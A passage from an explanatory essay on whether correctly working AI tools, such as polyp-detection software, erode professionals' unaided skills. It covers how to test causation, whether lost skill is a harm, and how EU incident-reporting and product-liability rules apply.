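The method assumes that, without the tool, the users' rate would have changed by the same amount as the non-users' rate. The two groups can start at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups' rates moved together for several years beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this can't prove it. The assumption would be wrong if clinics bought the software because their results were already slipping, or because they were about to take on many new patients. It would also be wrong for the radiologist, because only the hospital with AI gave its staff harder cases.

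The comparison needs a lot of data, because all four rates are uncertain. If each rate came from 800 colonoscopies, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 3-point loss would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 3. A study would need about 6,600 colonoscopies per rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same doctor.

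The Polish study had no comparison clinics that worked without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues want researchers to pay careful attention to control conditions in future trials.

### Timing, amount of use and recovery

In a staggered introduction, clinics start using the tool at different times, ideally in random order. If detection falls soon after each clinic starts, a single outside event is unlikely to be the cause. For instance, Poland's suspension of its screening programme could not explain a fall that began in March at one clinic and in October at another.

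Clinics still waiting for the tool make good controls, but using clinics that already have it can hide a loss. Suppose skill falls by 2 points every three months for the first year of use. Between October and January, a clinic that started in October would lose 2 points, and so would one that started the previous March. Comparing their losses would suggest that the tool had no effect.

Another sign that the tool caused the loss would be a dose-response relationship, in which people who use the tool more lose more skill. Any rival explanation would then have to explain why heavier users lost more. Colonoscopy studies have not shown this pattern so far, since the experienced Norwegian doctors used AI more than the Polish doctors but had no significant loss. This comparison is rough because researchers tested the two groups at different times.

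People who choose to use a tool heavily may also differ from those who don't, as in the chatbot experiments. Clinics could avoid this by randomly assigning doctors to have the software on for 20, 50 or 80 percent of their working days. Even then, skill loss might not rise steadily with use. If the cause is reduced attention, a few weeks of use could produce the whole effect.

Researchers can also look for recovery when people go back to working alone. The switch would not reverse ageing or most changes in the kind of patient a clinic sees. But its date has to be independent of the results. A clinic that turned off its software after an unusually bad three months would probably see some improvement by chance. Training can also confuse the result, as it did for the Finnish accountants, who took courses while regaining their skills. If nobody recovers, the tool could still have caused the loss,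 because some skills may need more than ordinary practice to come back.

### Whether a lost skill is a harm

Even a decline that the tool caused may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of their work less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist whose software looks for polyps could concentrate on exposing every fold of the colon, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to relying on calculators and autopilots.

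If doctors are reallocating their skills, they should get better at something else as they get worse at spotting polyps. Van de Sande and colleagues write that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study didn't measure how much of the colon doctors exposed or how well they judged what they found. Its results are equally consistent with doctors paying less attention.

Surgery offers a parallel. At a conference Tanner (2026) covered for Newsweek in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it.

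Chehade's story is a recollection without figures, and it refers to "many" complications, not all. The skill it describes also became less necessary because the new instruments became able, in effect, to fix their own problems. The equivalent for AI would be a system that could correct its own errors and keep working through a power cut or network failure, which better accuracy alone would not provide.

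Unaided skill therefore still matters when the tool is unavailable. At the same conference, Eric Poon of Duke Health, an American hospital network, said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". How much the skill matters depends on how often the tool is unavailable and whether the work can wait. A pilot has to land even if the automation fails, while a clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is back.

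People also need skill to check the tool's output. Even a system that has never made a mistake may still make one, and its user can't know in advance. Different errors require different skills. A doctor has to recognise normal tissue to reject a box drawn around it, but catching a polyp that the software missed requires searching the whole image, which is the part of the work the doctor is most likely to have stopped practising.

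Skill loss also affects the next generation, because experts who can no longer do a task alone will struggle to teach it. Poon asked how hospitals should train future doctors. People learn to exercise judgement in junior jobs, but according to the essay published by Social Europe, institutions tend to cut those jobs first because AI most easily matches the output of junior staff.

These replies don't show that everyone must keep every skill. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves consider reallocation unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, working poorly or misleading them. The remaining dispute is over which abilities those are and how many people need them. A large hospital might manage with a few radiologists who regularly read scans without AI, but an airline needs someone in every cockpit who can fly without automation.

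### How designers, employers and users share the cause

When a correct tool leads to skill loss, the cause is usually a combination of reasonable choices by several people rather than a faulty part. For example, a company designs software that marks every suspected polyp immediately. A hospital runs it all day to get through more patients. A doctor, seeing that it is nearly always right, gradually searches less.

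Measurement can't divide the blame neatly, because the remedies overlap. Suppose a doctor's detection rate fell by 6 points. A different design of the AI tool, regular days without AI, or more effort from the doctor might each have prevented 4 points of that fall. These add up to 12, twice the actual loss. Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have foreseen the loss and who could most easily have prevented it.

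Users often struggle to judge their own skill or limit their use of help. Some airline pilots overestimated how well they flew, and the chess players overused their help button despite knowing better. Employers can reasonably expect people to take part in the practice they provide, but it is unrealistic to rely on willpower as the main safeguard.

Designers have more control than users over how a tool affects learning. The chess experiment is good evidence, because a single button roughly halved players' improvement. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current colonoscopy devices do not warn doctors when they may have left part of the colon unexposed or are withdrawing the camera too quickly. Such warnings would support the parts of the examination that remain the doctor's job.

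AI developers seem to have paid little attention to skill loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the research on skill appears in medical, education and psychology journals, though AI developers are less likely to read those.

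Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on risks covered by law and on problems that would put customers off. They also think visible harms get more attention. A researcher can find violent text in a single reply, while a loss of skill may develop over hundreds of conversations. They say these explanations rest largely on their own perception.

Employers are best placed to prevent the loss, because they set the schedule, keep the records and decide whether staff get time to practise, but they may lack the incentive. The Social Europe essay describes the loss as "owned by no one". A manager who automates a team meets this year's budget, and nobody's targets include whether the team could work without the system in five years. An employer could change that by making a named manager responsible for how well staff perform without the system, with the authority to pay for practice.

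European law puts little pressure on employers to do so. The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 softened this duty, and the European Commission and national governments are now responsible for helping organisations build that knowledge. Even the stricter version was not meant to preserve unaided skill, and a doctor who knows exactly how detection software works can still lose the habit of searching for polyps.

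### Whether skill loss counts as an AI incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest of the official definitions of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines one as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI leads to harm. The tool does not have to fail, and the cause can be gradual and indirect. The harm must be to people's health (including psychological health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

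Lost skill is not on that list. If an endoscopist gets worse at unaided detection and a patient develops a cancer that the doctor would once have prevented, the case is an incident because of the patient's illness. If nobody has been harmed yet, the better label is "AI hazard", Perset and Aranda's term for circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and in July 2026 it classed deskilling as one. The entry, *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medical and Knowledge Work*, relies partly on the Polish study. It reports the fall in detection as 6 percent, but the fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. It also lists the harm as psychological and the people affected as workers, although the study did not measure doctors' mental health.

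The summary and the reasons for the classification are both labelled "AI generated", and a notice on the page warns against reporting its contents as the OECD's official view. The entry is therefore not an OECD ruling that deskilling is an incident. "Hazard" would have been more accurate on the evidence cited, because the Polish study did not show that any patient became ill as a result of deskilling.

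The AI Act is narrower. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report every serious incident, meaning "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly causes certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law does not define "incident", so in principle the word could cover harm from a tool that works correctly.

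The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes that reading difficult. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples are wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. An assistant that works correctly shows none of these problems. But the guidance is a draft, and it is meant to match the OECD's approach where possible, which would favour including harm from ordinary use.

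Under the draft, skill loss could still contribute to a reportable incident if the tool later broke down. For example, software for balancing a power grid might stop for an hour. Operators who have relied on it for years might then fail to contain the problem, causing a blackout that destroys equipment that takes years to replace. The downtime would count as the incident and the blackout as the harm. Investigators might find that the operators had lost skill, but the years of decline before the breakdown would not have triggered a report.

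The duty to report also falls on the provider, who usually has no record of how well a customer's staff work without the AI. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. This deadline suits a sudden failure better than a decline in skill that may take more than a year of data to detect.

For medical devices, which would normally include polyp detection software, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Other harms come under the EU's medical device rules, whose definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect". A doctor's lost skill could arguably count as a side-effect of the software, but the phrase seems to be meant for effects on patients.

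The reporting duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley reports that the July amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 if they are stand-alone, such as those used in hiring or education, and to 2 August 2028 if they are built into products such as medical devices. Cooley's summary does not mention the reporting duty separately.

### Who can claim compensation

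The EU's revised product liability rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), make manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring them to prove negligence. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their laws. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament five days before that deadline.

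A doctor could not use these rules to claim for lost skill. The directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. Lost earnings count only if they result from one of these, so a surgeon could claim for earnings lost because a robot injured her hand, but not for earnings lost because her skills faded.

A patient who developed cancer after a deskilled doctor missed a growth would have suffered a kind of damage the law covers, but would also have to show that the software was defective. Software is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its design, instructions and foreseeable uses. The patient could argue that the manufacturer should have expected doctors to search less and should have warned hospitals to schedule practice without AI, but this would be difficult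 to argue if the software found everything the manufacturer promised it would.

Proving the link would be difficult too. Courts presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage, which does not help when the AI works correctly. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the science makes proof excessively difficult, but the patient must first show that the defect or link is likely. That would be hard at present because colonoscopy studies have had conflicting results on whether AI causes any skill loss.

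The manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, because the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by supplying updates.

If a court found the software defective, the hospital's failure to maintain its doctors' skills would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient. The directive allows a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or someone they are responsible for. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but the limit is 25 years when an injury, such as cancer, takes a long time to appear. The patient could also sue the hospital or the doctor under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

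The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive the rules. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough.

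Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. An exploding charger is defective, so the comparison doesn't help with a tool that does what its maker promised. For such a tool, requiring employers to test and maintain their workers' ability to do essential tasks without AI would be more useful than another rule about faulty products, because the requirement would apply before anyone was hurt.
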